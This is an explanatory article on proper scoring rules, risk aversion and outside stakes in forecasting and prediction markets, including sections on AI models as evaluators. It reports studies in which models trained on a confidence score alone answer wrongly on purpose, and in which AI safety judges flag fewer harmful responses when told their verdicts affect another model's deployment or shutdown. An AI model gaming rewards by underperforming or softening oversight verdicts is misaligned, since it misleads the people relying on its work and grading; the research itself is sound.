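# Scored reporters with outside stakes in outcomes or in other reporters' scores

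## What a proper scoring rule guarantees and what it assumes

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. Meteorologists first used such rules to grade weather forecasts. Public forecasting tournaments now use them to rank competitors, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models that output confidence levels.

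The guarantee assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, but forecasters often care about other things too. A forecaster may own shares in the company whose merger is in question, or may have agreed to split the prize money with the other forecasters. This forecaster has an *outside stake*, which is something to gain or lose, other than their own score, that depends on the event, on the report or on other reporters' scores. Some outside stakes don't affect honesty even when they are very large, while others undermine it even when they are small. Much of this difference follows from the arithmetic of the scoring rules.

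### One evaluator and one answer

For example, an evaluator might read an answer to an exam question and state the probability that it is correct, after which someone checks the answer against the key. The evaluator's *belief* p is the probability they hold, and their *report* r is the probability they state. The outcome x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A scoring rule is a formula that determines the evaluator's payment from r and x.

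Some plausible scoring formulas reward misreporting. Suppose an evaluator reports a probability r that an answer is correct, and their score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which is r if the answer is correct and 1 − r if it is wrong. An evaluator who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.70 from reporting 1. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar case in which a friend who forecasts the weather also does best by exaggerating.

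The first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" was Glenn Brier in 1950, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. His quadratic rule, the *Brier score*, pays

1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is correct, and 1 − r² if it is wrong.

The amount subtracted is the squared distance between the report and the truth. An evaluator with belief p therefore expects p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²], and multiplying this out gives

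1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The evaluator chooses only r, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when r equals p and lowers the average score otherwise. If the evaluator's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average. Reporting 0.9 scores higher if the answer is correct (0.99 against 0.91) but much lower if it is wrong (0.19 against 0.51), so the average falls by 0.04 to 0.75.

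| Report, with belief 0.7 | Brier score if correct | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −∞ |

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Strict propriety is the more useful condition because a rule that pays everyone the same fixed sum, whatever they report, is also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the first clear statement of the condition to John McCarthy in 1956. Some authors write scores as penalties, but here a higher score is always better.

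The loss from a misreport grows with its square, so being off by 0.1 loses 0.01, and being off by 0.01 loses only 0.0001. Because small misreports lose so little, a modest outside reward for slanting the report will produce some slant. The operator can multiply every payment by a hundred, which multiplies the loss from any misreport by a hundred without changing which report scores best, but very small misreports will still lose almost nothing.

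### The logarithmic score and the function G

The other widely used rule is the *logarithmic score*, which is also strictly proper. It gives ln r if the answer is correct and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. These scores are never positive, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. The main practical difference from the Brier score is that the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more severely. An evaluator who reports certainty and is wrong loses 1 under the Brier score, but the loss under the logarithmic score is unlimited. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score when the buyer of the forecast needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

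Every strictly proper rule, including these two, can be described by a function G(p), the expected score of an honest reporter with belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both functions are lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at p = 0 and p = 1, because a reporter who knows more expects to score more. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that a strictly proper rule always has a strictly convex G, a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and that any strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule.

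The tangent to G at the report r gives both payments. Its height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. For the Brier score and a report of 0.9, G is 0.91 and its slope is 0.8, so the tangent's height is 0.99 at 1 and 0.19 at 0, the same two payments as in the table. Its height at 0.7 is 0.75, which is the expected payment for someone who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9. Reporting 0.7 would give an expected payment of 0.79, the height of G at 0.7, so the expected loss from misreporting is 0.04. There is always such a loss, because G is strictly convex and so lies above each tangent everywhere except where they touch. The loss from a given misreport is larger where G bends sharply.

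### From one reporter to a market

A *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, scores many reporters in sequence. The market displays a current probability, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one.

Suppose the displayed probability starts at 0.5 and the market uses the Brier score. Ann believes 0.7 and moves the display there. She gains 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it does not, so by her own belief her expected gain is 0.04. Bob believes 0.6 and moves the display to 0.6. He loses 0.07 if the event happens and gains 0.13 if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.01 by his own belief. Neither can change the probability they found on arrival, so subtracting its score does not change which report is best for them. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret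 Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) describes each trader as in effect paying the previous trader's score. The intermediate payments cancel, and the organiser owes only the last score minus the first, which is 0.09 if the event happens and −0.11 (a small profit) if it does not.

Honesty in such a market requires the trader to treat each trade as the only one, a condition that isn't needed for a lone evaluator. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, points out that a trader who can come back later may gain by withholding information, or by misleading others and then correcting them.

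### Five assumptions

The calculation for the lone evaluator relied not only on the scoring formula but also on the reporter maximising only the expected score and on p staying the same whatever the reporter does. These conditions can be broken down into five assumptions.

1. The reporter values money linearly, so that a second hundred dollars is worth as much as the first. Economists call such a person risk-neutral. A risk-averse reporter gives up some expected score for a safer one, and under the quadratic rule shades the report towards 0.5.
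2. The reporter has nothing else riding on the event. A risk-averse reporter who does can use the report for *hedging*, that is, to offset the other risk and not to express a belief.
3. The reporter does not care how anyone uses the report. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and a forecaster related to the hall's owner, who gains by overstating the chance of rain.
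4. The reporter cannot affect the event. One who can may forecast failure with confidence and then bring the failure about.
5. The reporter has no share in other reporters' scores. Reporters who disagree and pool their payments can agree on a joint misreport that raises the total whatever happens, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, illustrate with three experts on the chance of rain.

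Risk neutrality is the most often stated assumption. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* calls it standard and cites 1970 work by Winkler and Murphy, who calculated that under quadratic scoring, risk-seeking reporters give sharper probabilities than they hold and risk-averse reporters give flatter ones.

The assumptions about money and about the event interact. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied how an expert's stated probability depends on their attitude to money and their other stakes. When the expert valued money linearly, the stated probability equalled the belief. When the expert did not, scoring rules distorted the report even with no other stake, although the distortion faded as the payments shrank towards zero. Nonlinear preferences combined with a stake in the event could also push the report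 away from the belief. So a stake in the event should not distort the report of someone who values money linearly, as one line of algebra shows.

### Why a stake in the event alone drops out

Let V(x) be whatever the reporter gains or loses from the event itself: V(1) if it happens, V(0) if it does not. The total payment is the score plus V(x), and its expected value is

expected score of r + pV(1) + (1 − p)V(0).

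The report r does not appear in the second and third terms. They change the reporter's payoff by the same amount whatever the reporter says, so the best report is the same with or without them.

If the evaluator gets a bonus of 10 when the answer is correct, a belief of 0.7 makes the bonus worth 7 in expectation. The expected total is now 7.79 for an honest report and 7.75 for a report of 0.9, so the difference is still 0.04. It would be the same with a bonus of ten thousand, because the evaluator's report can't affect whether the answer is correct. For this reason Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the outcome, and Neyman gives the same justification, that the expert has no control over the outcome.

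The result requires that V not depend on r. Suppose the bonus for a correct answer is replaced with a bonus of 0.1 × r, which rewards a higher report whatever the outcome. An evaluator who believes 0.7 then does best by reporting 0.75, because a small exaggeration lowers the expected score by less than it raises the bonus. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company's outside interest may or may not depend on the reported probability. A drug maker sells more vaccine in a bad flu season. If that is its only interest, and it is risk-neutral, the interest does not affect how it trades in a market on flu activity. But if the public health authority uses the market's final probability to decide how much vaccine to buy, the company profits from a higher probability and has a reason to push it up.

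### What an AI evaluator can have at stake

Language models now do a lot of evaluation, and they have no shares to hedge. During reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward, reward takes the place of money. The usual training objective is average reward, which is risk-neutral by construction. Whether the trained model acts as if it valued reward linearly, or at all, is an empirical question.

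The simplest outside stake for such a model is a second term in its reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. For any given answer, the first part is a V(x), so, as they prove, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being correct. On a set of questions that require combining several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same two-part reward.

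These models also choose the answer, however, so they can influence x. Without the correctness term, they could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 1. Adding the correctness reward raises the honest attempt to 1.49 and leaves the deliberately wrong answer at 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with and without the correctness term, and without it accuracy fell almost to zero. They also tried doubling the weight of the Brier part, which in theory rewards deliberate failure whenever the chance of success is below one half. On one set of questions, accuracy then dropped from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and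 from 21% to under 10% on the hard ones. None of these rewards favours misstating confidence, but some can favour giving a wrong answer. An evaluator that grades somebody else's work can't gain this way, because it doesn't choose the answer.

An AI evaluator might also favour one result over another without any explicit reward for it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge fixed sets of responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about how the verdicts would affect the model being judged. One judge flagged 33.1% of a group of subtly harmful responses under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the model's deployment to millions of users. Warnings that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown mostly reduced flagging too. Only one judge produced written reasoning, and that reasoning never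 mentioned the consequences.

The experiment does not show whether this shift reflects sympathy for the model being judged. The neutral prompt had no extra sentence, so some of the shift may come from the mere presence of one. The researchers suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict, since the prospect of deployment should have made a judge that reasoned about consequences stricter. The judges also had no scoring rule that penalized leniency. If the shift does reflect a preference, that preference concerns what the verdict will cause, so it depends on the report and does not cancel as V(x) does.

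## Gaining or losing from an event one cannot influence

Under a proper scoring rule, someone who profits from an event usually doesn't overstate its probability, though people commonly expect them to. This assumes that they can't influence the event and gain nothing from the forecast except the score. For example, a shareholder who forecasts whether a merger will go through reports honestly if they value money linearly, because the stake doesn't affect which report is best for them. If they are risk-averse, they report a probability below the one they believe, and the gap can be large.

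### The marginal-utility formula

An extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse person who is already richer. Let u(W) be the reporter's utility from wealth W. Its slope u′(W), the *marginal utility*, is the value of one more unit of money at that wealth, and for a risk-averse person it falls as W rises. Let W₁ be the reporter's total wealth if the event happens and W₀ the total if it does not, counting both the outside stake and the score. The reporter chooses r to maximise

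p u(W₁) + (1 − p) u(W₀).

A small increase in r raises S₁(r), the score if the event happens, and lowers S₀(r), the score if it does not. At a given r, the ratio of these two changes is the same under every smooth strictly proper rule. A risk-neutral person whose belief is r must not gain by reporting anything else, so rS₁′(r) + (1 − r)S₀′(r) = 0. Therefore S₁′(r) = (1 − r)G″(r) and S₀′(r) = −rG″(r), where G″ measures how sharply the function G from the previous section bends. For the Brier score G″ is 2, so the slopes are 2(1 − r) and −2r.

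At the best report, a small increase in r gains as much utility in one outcome as it loses in the other:

p u′(W₁)(1 − r)G″(r) = (1 − p) u′(W₀) r G″(r).

As long as G″ is positive it cancels, which leaves

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

The reported odds equal the believed odds times the ratio of marginal utilities in the two outcomes. Economists call the reported probability r the *risk-neutral probability*, because a risk-neutral person who believed r would accept the same small bets as this reporter.

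Suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that u′(W) = 1/W. The reporter has 100, will receive another 50 if the event happens, and believes its probability is 0.7. The score is small enough to leave out of wealth. The believed odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the ratio of marginal utilities is 100/150, or 0.67. Multiplying the two gives reported odds of 1.56, or a probability of 0.61, so the reporter understates the probability of the event it profits from.

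Under the Brier score, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.61 lowers the payment by 0.06 if the event happens and raises it by 0.12 if it does not, for an average loss of about 0.008. But the reporter loses money when it has 150 and gains money when it has only 100, so the misreport provides a small amount of insurance.

| Stake if the event happens | Ratio of marginal utilities | Report with belief 0.7 | Report with belief 0.3 |
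|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 50 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| None | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gain of 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Gain of 100 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Gain of 900 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

A homeowner who would lose half their wealth in a flood overstates the chance of one, because a higher forecast earns a larger scoring payment if the flood happens, when the homeowner is short of money.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help, because G″ has dropped out of the formula. The Brier and logarithmic scores both produce a report of 0.61. Larger payments don't help much either, because they raise the cost of a misreport and its insurance value by the same proportion. If the Brier score paid up to 1,000, the report would still be only 0.62, since payments of that size are themselves a risk that the reporter wants to reduce. Even with no outside stake, the report would be 0.63.

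Armantier and Treich (2010) point out in *Eliciting Beliefs* that a trader in a market scoring rule acquires a stake by trading, because the trader owes the previous trader's score, which depends on the event. Bob found the display at 0.7 and believed the probability was 0.6. If he is risk-averse, he stops short of 0.6. Risk aversion pulls his report towards 0.7, where he risks nothing, rather than towards 0.5. With logarithmic utility and wealth of 100, he would report 0.6005, a negligible difference. If all the payments were a hundred times larger, he would stop at 0.63.

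### When the common claim is right

A risk-seeking reporter overstates the probability of the event it profits from. If utility is the square of wealth, an extra dollar is worth more to the reporter the richer the reporter is, and the report in the example rises to 0.78.

A dollar can also be worth more in one outcome than in another for reasons unrelated to wealth, and economists call such preferences *state-dependent*. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She believes the chance of recovery is 10%. She values money linearly, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. Under the quadratic rule, her believed odds of 1 to 9 become reported odds of 9 to 1, so she reports 90%. The earlier result, that a stake does not distort the report of someone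 who values money linearly, therefore holds only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes.

The multiplier in this example is extreme, but less extreme ones cause the same difficulty. Someone who sees only the 90% can explain it by a belief of 90% and a multiplier of 1, by a belief of 10% and a multiplier of 81, or by any combination in between. Tsakas shows that choices among bets on the event can't distinguish these explanations, because doubling the value of money in one outcome affects every bet in the same way as doubling the odds of that outcome. The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar case in correspondence with Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability assumes that the problem doesn't arise. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

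This matters for research on wishful thinking, which compares the stated probabilities of people who want different things to happen. Suppose the evidence supports 0.70, and a hopeful investor with the stake of 50 believes 0.78. The insurance motive lowers the investor's report to 0.70, so a researcher who took the report at face value would wrongly conclude that the investor was unbiased.

### Other ways of asking

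In 1988, Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler compared scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability. In a lottery procedure, the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance, and the questioner adjusts that chance until the expert is indifferent. In the promissory-note procedure, the expert names a fair price for a note that pays out if the event happens.

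An advantage of the lottery procedure is that an expert without an outside stake should be indifferent when the known chance equals their belief, whatever their attitude to risk, because both options offer the same prize. Kadane and Winkler called the absence of a stake the *no-stakes condition* and found that nonlinear utility can distort all three methods when the condition fails.

The reason the lottery procedure fails is easy to work out. Let D₁ be the extra utility from winning the prize if the event happens, and D₀ the extra utility if it does not. A prize that depends on the event is worth pD₁. The same prize with a known chance q, drawn independently, is worth q[pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀]. The expert is indifferent when

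q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × D₁/D₀.

For a small prize, D₁/D₀ is nearly the ratio of marginal utilities, so the answer in the running example is again about 0.61. A small promissory note gives the same number. All three methods are therefore wrong by the same amount, so an operator cannot detect the distortion by comparing their results.

### Payment in lottery tickets

Experimenters have a well-known method for removing risk aversion over the score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates the problem this method addresses with an analyst who believes an event has a probability of 0.75 and receives a Brier score multiplied by 100. An honest report earns either 93.75 or 43.75, with an average of 81.25, while a report of 0.5 earns a certain 75. A sufficiently cautious analyst therefore reports 0.5.

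Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, instead let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the reporter wins if the squared error of the report is below that number. The chance of winning is then 1 minus the squared error, which is the Brier score. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports it has a 79% chance of winning, and any other report lowers that chance. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger one wants the highest chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk.

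The evidence that people behave this way is mixed but fairly encouraging. In Hossain and Okui's laboratory test, lottery payment brought reported probabilities closer to the true ones than the ordinary quadratic rule did. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found evidence that lottery payment made people act as if their utility were linear. In an earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, however, lottery payment did worse than money at inducing risk-neutral behaviour.

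Even if the method works perfectly, it does not remove the effect of an outside stake. Suppose the prize is 10 and the reporter from the running example again has 150 if the event happens and 100 if it does not. Winning adds ln 160 − ln 150 = 0.065 to the reporter's utility in the richer outcome and ln 110 − ln 100 = 0.095 in the poorer one. Apart from a constant, expected utility is

p × 0.065 × S₁(r) + (1 − p) × 0.095 × S₀(r).

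This is an ordinary proper score with the two outcomes reweighted. The best odds to report are 2.33 × 0.68, or 1.58, so the reported probability is still about 0.61. Compared with an honest report, this report lowers the chance of winning from 91% to 85% if the event happens and raises it from 51% to about 62% if the event does not happen. The prize is 10 in both outcomes, but it is worth more to the reporter when the reporter is poor.

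Hossain and Okui say in a footnote that the method fails if the reporter has a personal stake that the experimenter can't observe. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, notes that lottery payment still assumes state-independent preferences. According to Armantier and Treich, the method would recover the belief if the stake were also in lottery tickets. The stake and the score would then add up to a single chance of winning one prize. The reporter's utility is linear in that chance, so the stake would cancel. This is possible in a laboratory, where the experimenter creates the stake, but nobody can convert a forecaster's shares or house into lottery tickets.

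Liu and Saona pay in money and design the payments for a reporter whose risk aversion the operator knows. The reporter has exponential utility, −exp(−θW), where θ measures risk aversion. They show that a rule makes this reporter honest exactly when the transformed payments exp(−θs) are tangents to a positive concave function, much as the payments in an ordinary proper rule are tangents to G. Their model has no outside stake. Adding a gain of Δ if the event happens multiplies the reported odds by exp(−θΔ), however large the score. With θ = 0.01 and a gain of 50, the factor is 0.61, and a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.59. As with lottery tickets, correcting for risk aversion over the score does not remove the distortion from the stake. An operator who knew both θ and Δ could undo it by dividing the reported odds by the factor.

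An operator who doesn't know θ might settle for asking which outcome is more likely. Liu and Saona find that rules which work for every θ can do little more than that. Apart from special payments for reports of certainty, such a rule pays a fixed amount for naming the right side and a smaller fixed amount for naming the wrong one. Even then, a stake can lead the reporter to name the less likely outcome. In the running example with a belief of 0.55, a prize of 10 is worth more to the reporter if it is paid when the event does not happen, despite the lower probability.

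### What can be learned when the stake is hidden

Most operators will not know what their forecasters own. In 1995, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved that an experimenter who does not know a person's stake cannot recover that person's beliefs from their marginal rates of substitution, which are how much money they would give up in one outcome to get a little more in the other. According to Armantier and Treich, this holds even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and runs several experiments.

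In the running example, a person who believes the event has probability 0.7 and has a hidden gain of 50 reports 0.61, and so does a person who believes 0.61 and has no stake. Their answers match for every small payment on the event, so repeating the question with another small payment does not distinguish them.

Larger payments can reveal more, because they change the reporter's wealth enough for the curvature of utility to show. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, developed two kinds of procedure for hidden random wealth. One relies on utility being bounded, and approaches the true belief as the payments grow without limit. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, uses a similar limit. Logarithmic utility isn't bounded, but the report still moves toward the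 true belief as the prize grows. The lottery-ticket report rises from 0.61 at a prize of 10 to 0.68 at 10,000 and 0.69 at a million, because the original difference in wealth between 100 and 150 hardly matters when the prize is enormous. Tsakas objects that an experimenter would have to spend extremely large sums or make the payments hypothetical. A larger lottery prize also doesn't change the distortion if a dollar is worth twice as much in one outcome as in the other at every level of wealth.

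In Jaffray and Karni's other procedure, the experimenter infers the hidden wealth from the person's choices before asking about probabilities. In the example, the reporter with the stake answers 0.61 when the prize is 10 and 0.63 when it is 100, while the reporter without a stake answers 0.61 both times. An experimenter who knew that utility was logarithmic and that the reporter would have 100 if the event did not happen could use the two answers to solve for both the belief and the stake. But the two answers differ by only two percentage points, and ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could easily hide a difference that small. Tsakas adds that the procedure works only if the stake is money, whereas people often prefer one outcome for other reasons.

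His own remedy is to ask the wife a different question. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial with an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which he received. The experimenter asks her how likely it is that her husband had the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. She is paid for the first answer only if he recovers and for the second only if he does not. Within each case his health is fixed, so a given sum is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, and she has no reason to misreport.

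Suppose she believes he has a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo and a 40% chance on the drug. Her honest answers for the chance that he was given the placebo are 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 if he recovers and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 if he does not. The average of these two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal the overall chance of a placebo, 0.5. The overall chance she gives his recovery must therefore be 0.25. Her chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1, the belief she would not have reported directly.

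The experimenter can replace the trial with other evidence of uncertain quality, for example by telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan. The experimenter does not need to know her stake, but she must be indifferent about the substitute question once she knows her husband's health. The method also requires careful conditional reasoning, and errors in either answer carry through to the result. For people who do not update their beliefs by the rules of probability, Tsakas suggests collecting further data and correcting for their errors.

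### How people with stakes report in experiments

Armantier and Treich (2013) tested the theory on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso in June 2009. Each student judged thirty events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 rows in a table rather than stating a probability directly. Each row listed one payment if the event occurred and another if it did not. The payments followed the quadratic rule, with a maximum of 4,000 CFA francs, or about nine dollars. One randomly drawn event determined everyone's earnings.

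In two of the seven groups, participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. Two other groups could bet on the event with money from the experimenters. The other three groups had no stake and differed only in the size of the payments or whether they were real. The table gives each group's size, the probability at which the typical report was accurate, and the report for a 90% event, calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the simplest dice events.

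| Group | Participants | Probability reported accurately | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 43 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 41 | 0.425 | 0.79 |
| Bonus of 8,000 | 44 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Bet that pays double | 41 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Bet that pays fourfold | 41 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Scores ten times larger | 43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Scores ten times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

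Participants who would receive a bonus if a likely event occurred reported lower probabilities for it than those with no stake, as the theory predicts. The larger bonus lowered the typical report for a 90% event by about 10 percentage points. The bonuses made no clear difference for the least likely events.

The theory was less successful at predicting the probability at which reports are accurate. A risk-averse reporter should be honest when an honest report would give them the same total whether or not the event occurs. Without a stake, this happens at a probability of 0.5. With the bonus of 2,000, it happens at 0.25, where the reporter receives 3,750 either way. With the bonus of 8,000, it never happens, because the bonus alone exceeds any possible score, so every report should be too low. The estimates of 0.425 and 0.39 moved in the right direction but much less than predicted.

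Yet the response was large relative to the participants' likely wealth. Armantier and Treich say 40,000 francs was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, so the larger bonus was about a fifth of a month's pay. For someone with logarithmic utility and a year of that pay in savings, the bonus would lower the report for a 90% event by well under one percentage point. If the experiment's payments were instead that person's only money, the formula would give 0.78 without a bonus and 0.65 with the larger one. The observed reports, 0.84 and 0.74, are much closer to this second calculation. Participants apparently weighed the bonus mainly against their other earnings that day, so small stakes may distort reports more than one would expect from participants' total wealth.

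The groups without stakes show that larger rewards don't necessarily produce better reports. Multiplying the scores by ten pushed reports further towards 0.5, which suggests that the participants became relatively more averse to risk as the sums grew. Hypothetical payments produced the least biased reports but also the noisiest.

The bets gave participants another way to spread their risk. In theory, someone who bets part of their money on the double-or-nothing terms should report 0.5 whatever they believe, because they can adjust the size of the bet to their belief and use the report only to even out the payments. Participants didn't go as far as reporting 0.5, but those who bet more on an event tended to understate its probability more, as if they were using the score to insure the bet.

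Experiments on games can create the same incentive by accident. Players often predict an opponent's move while also earning money that depends on it. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) compares this arrangement with a design that in theory makes hedging impossible, to test whether players use their predictions to hedge. According to Armantier and Treich, the paper's remedy is to pay each player at random for either the game or the prediction. A player never receives both payments, so neither payment can insure against a loss on the other.

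They found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge was very prominent. When it was obvious and the incentive was strong, many players hedged. The bias also spread beyond those players, because some expected others to hedge and changed their own play in response. These findings fit those from Burkina Faso, where the bonus was conspicuous, the sums were large for the participants, and participants faced the same choice thirty times. An investor asked for a forecast about their own company may be in a similar position, with a stake far larger than any likely payment for the forecast. Neither experiment measured how such investors report.

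### A model trained to maximise expected reward

For a model that maximises average reward, each extra unit of reward counts the same whatever the total, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and a bonus for one outcome creates no insurance motive. This changes if the developer applies a curved function to the total reward before training averages it, because that function then acts as u. Suppose the total is a bonus of 1 for a correct answer plus the Brier score of the stated confidence, and the developer takes its square root to limit extreme values. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.58 then gives the highest expected reward. Capping the total at 1 distorts the stated confidence much more, because a correct answer would earn the full reward whatever the confidence. The score would matter only when the answer was wrong, so the best confidence to state would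 be 0.

Scoring the two outcomes unequally has the same effect as the wife's state-dependent utility. Suppose a developer scores a model's confidence on every correct answer but on only half of the wrong ones, perhaps because some errors are hard to confirm, and gives no reward for confidence on the rest. The score for a correct answer then has twice the weight of the score for a wrong one, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting double the odds it believes. If it believes an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, it does best by reporting 0.82, even though its objective is linear in reward.

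## Reporters who hold positions in several markets

People who trade in several prediction markets may make a trade that doesn't reflect their beliefs, either to hedge against a loss elsewhere or to mislead other people. A trader who misleads accepts a loss in one market so that others make mistakes in another. Hedging requires some aversion to risk, as in the previous section, but misleading others can be profitable even for a risk-neutral trader.

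### Insurance bought in a prediction market

In the summer of 2026 an insurer used Kalshi, a US exchange whose contracts pay $1 if an event happens, to cover the playoff bonuses that Louisiana State University might owe its football coach. Marcello (2026) reported in *Insurance company placed Kalshi trades worth up to $3 million* that the five trades exactly matched the university's maximum liability. O'Boyle (2026) reported in *LSU Football Coach Kiffin's Bonuses Hedged Using $3 Million Kalshi Trades* that there was one trade for each stage, from reaching the playoff to winning the championship. The insurer paid $662,500 and would collect $3 million if the team won the title.

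That is about 22 cents per dollar of maximum payout, averaged over five events with different chances, so it isn't the probability of a title. The buyer's willingness to pay also doesn't reveal what the buyer believed, because an insurer compares the exchange's price with what reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, charge. *Insurer hedges LSU's $3 million coaching bonus through Kalshi* (Recamara, 2026) reports that two basketball hedges on Kalshi cost about half the reinsurance rate. If an insurer thinks an event has a 5% chance and a reinsurer charges 12 cents per dollar of cover, paying 6 cents on an exchange is a good deal, even though the insurer expects to lose money on the contract.

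A hedge of this kind can move a price substantially. Suppose a market uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, with scores multiplied by $10,000, and shows a probability of 5%. A hedger who needs $10,000 if the event happens buys 10,000 contracts, which multiplies the odds by 2.72 and raises the probability to 12.5%. The hedger pays $824 for contracts worth $500 at the old probability, so the insurance costs $324. Anyone who still believes the probability is 5% can now sell until the price returns to that level, for an expected profit of $324.

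Other traders will take that profit if they know the purchase was a hedge, have money to spare and don't mind the risk. If they think there is an even chance that the buyer had information justifying 12.5%, their estimate becomes 8.75%, and they stop selling when the price falls to that level. If many people need the same insurance at once, the sellers take on a risk they can't spread, and the price has to stay above their estimate to compensate them. Chen and colleagues describe how the economist Colin Camerer tried and failed to shift racetrack odds with large bets that carried no information. Camerer suspected that he failed because some bettors never tried to infer anything from the bets.

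Traders may fail to collect even a riskless profit. In 2012 a contract on Mitt Romney winning the US presidential election cost $0.196 on the exchange Betfair and $0.298 on its rival Intrade. Pennock, a computer scientist at Microsoft, points out that a trader who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would have gained about ten cents per contract before fees, whoever won.

The Louisiana trades may not have moved the public price at all, because the two sides negotiated them privately as block trades. Kalshi's *Block trades* requires each such trade to cover at least 25,000 contracts at a "fair and reasonable" price, and Kalshi publishes these trades separately from ordinary ones. The company advertises them as a way to build a large position without moving the public price. In return, the hedger gives up the price competition among market makers that the exchange provides, according to InGame,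 the news site that published O'Boyle's report. The public price can still move later if the seller buys the same contracts there to reduce its own risk.

Outsiders can easily misread a hedge. In 2026 Semafor's *A soccer team bet against itself* reported that a Spanish club had bet millions of dollars on its own relegation, which it ultimately avoided. A trader who believed the report might have concluded that the club's management expected relegation. O'Boyle later explained that an insurance company had placed the trades to cover a policy.

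### The same bet at two prices

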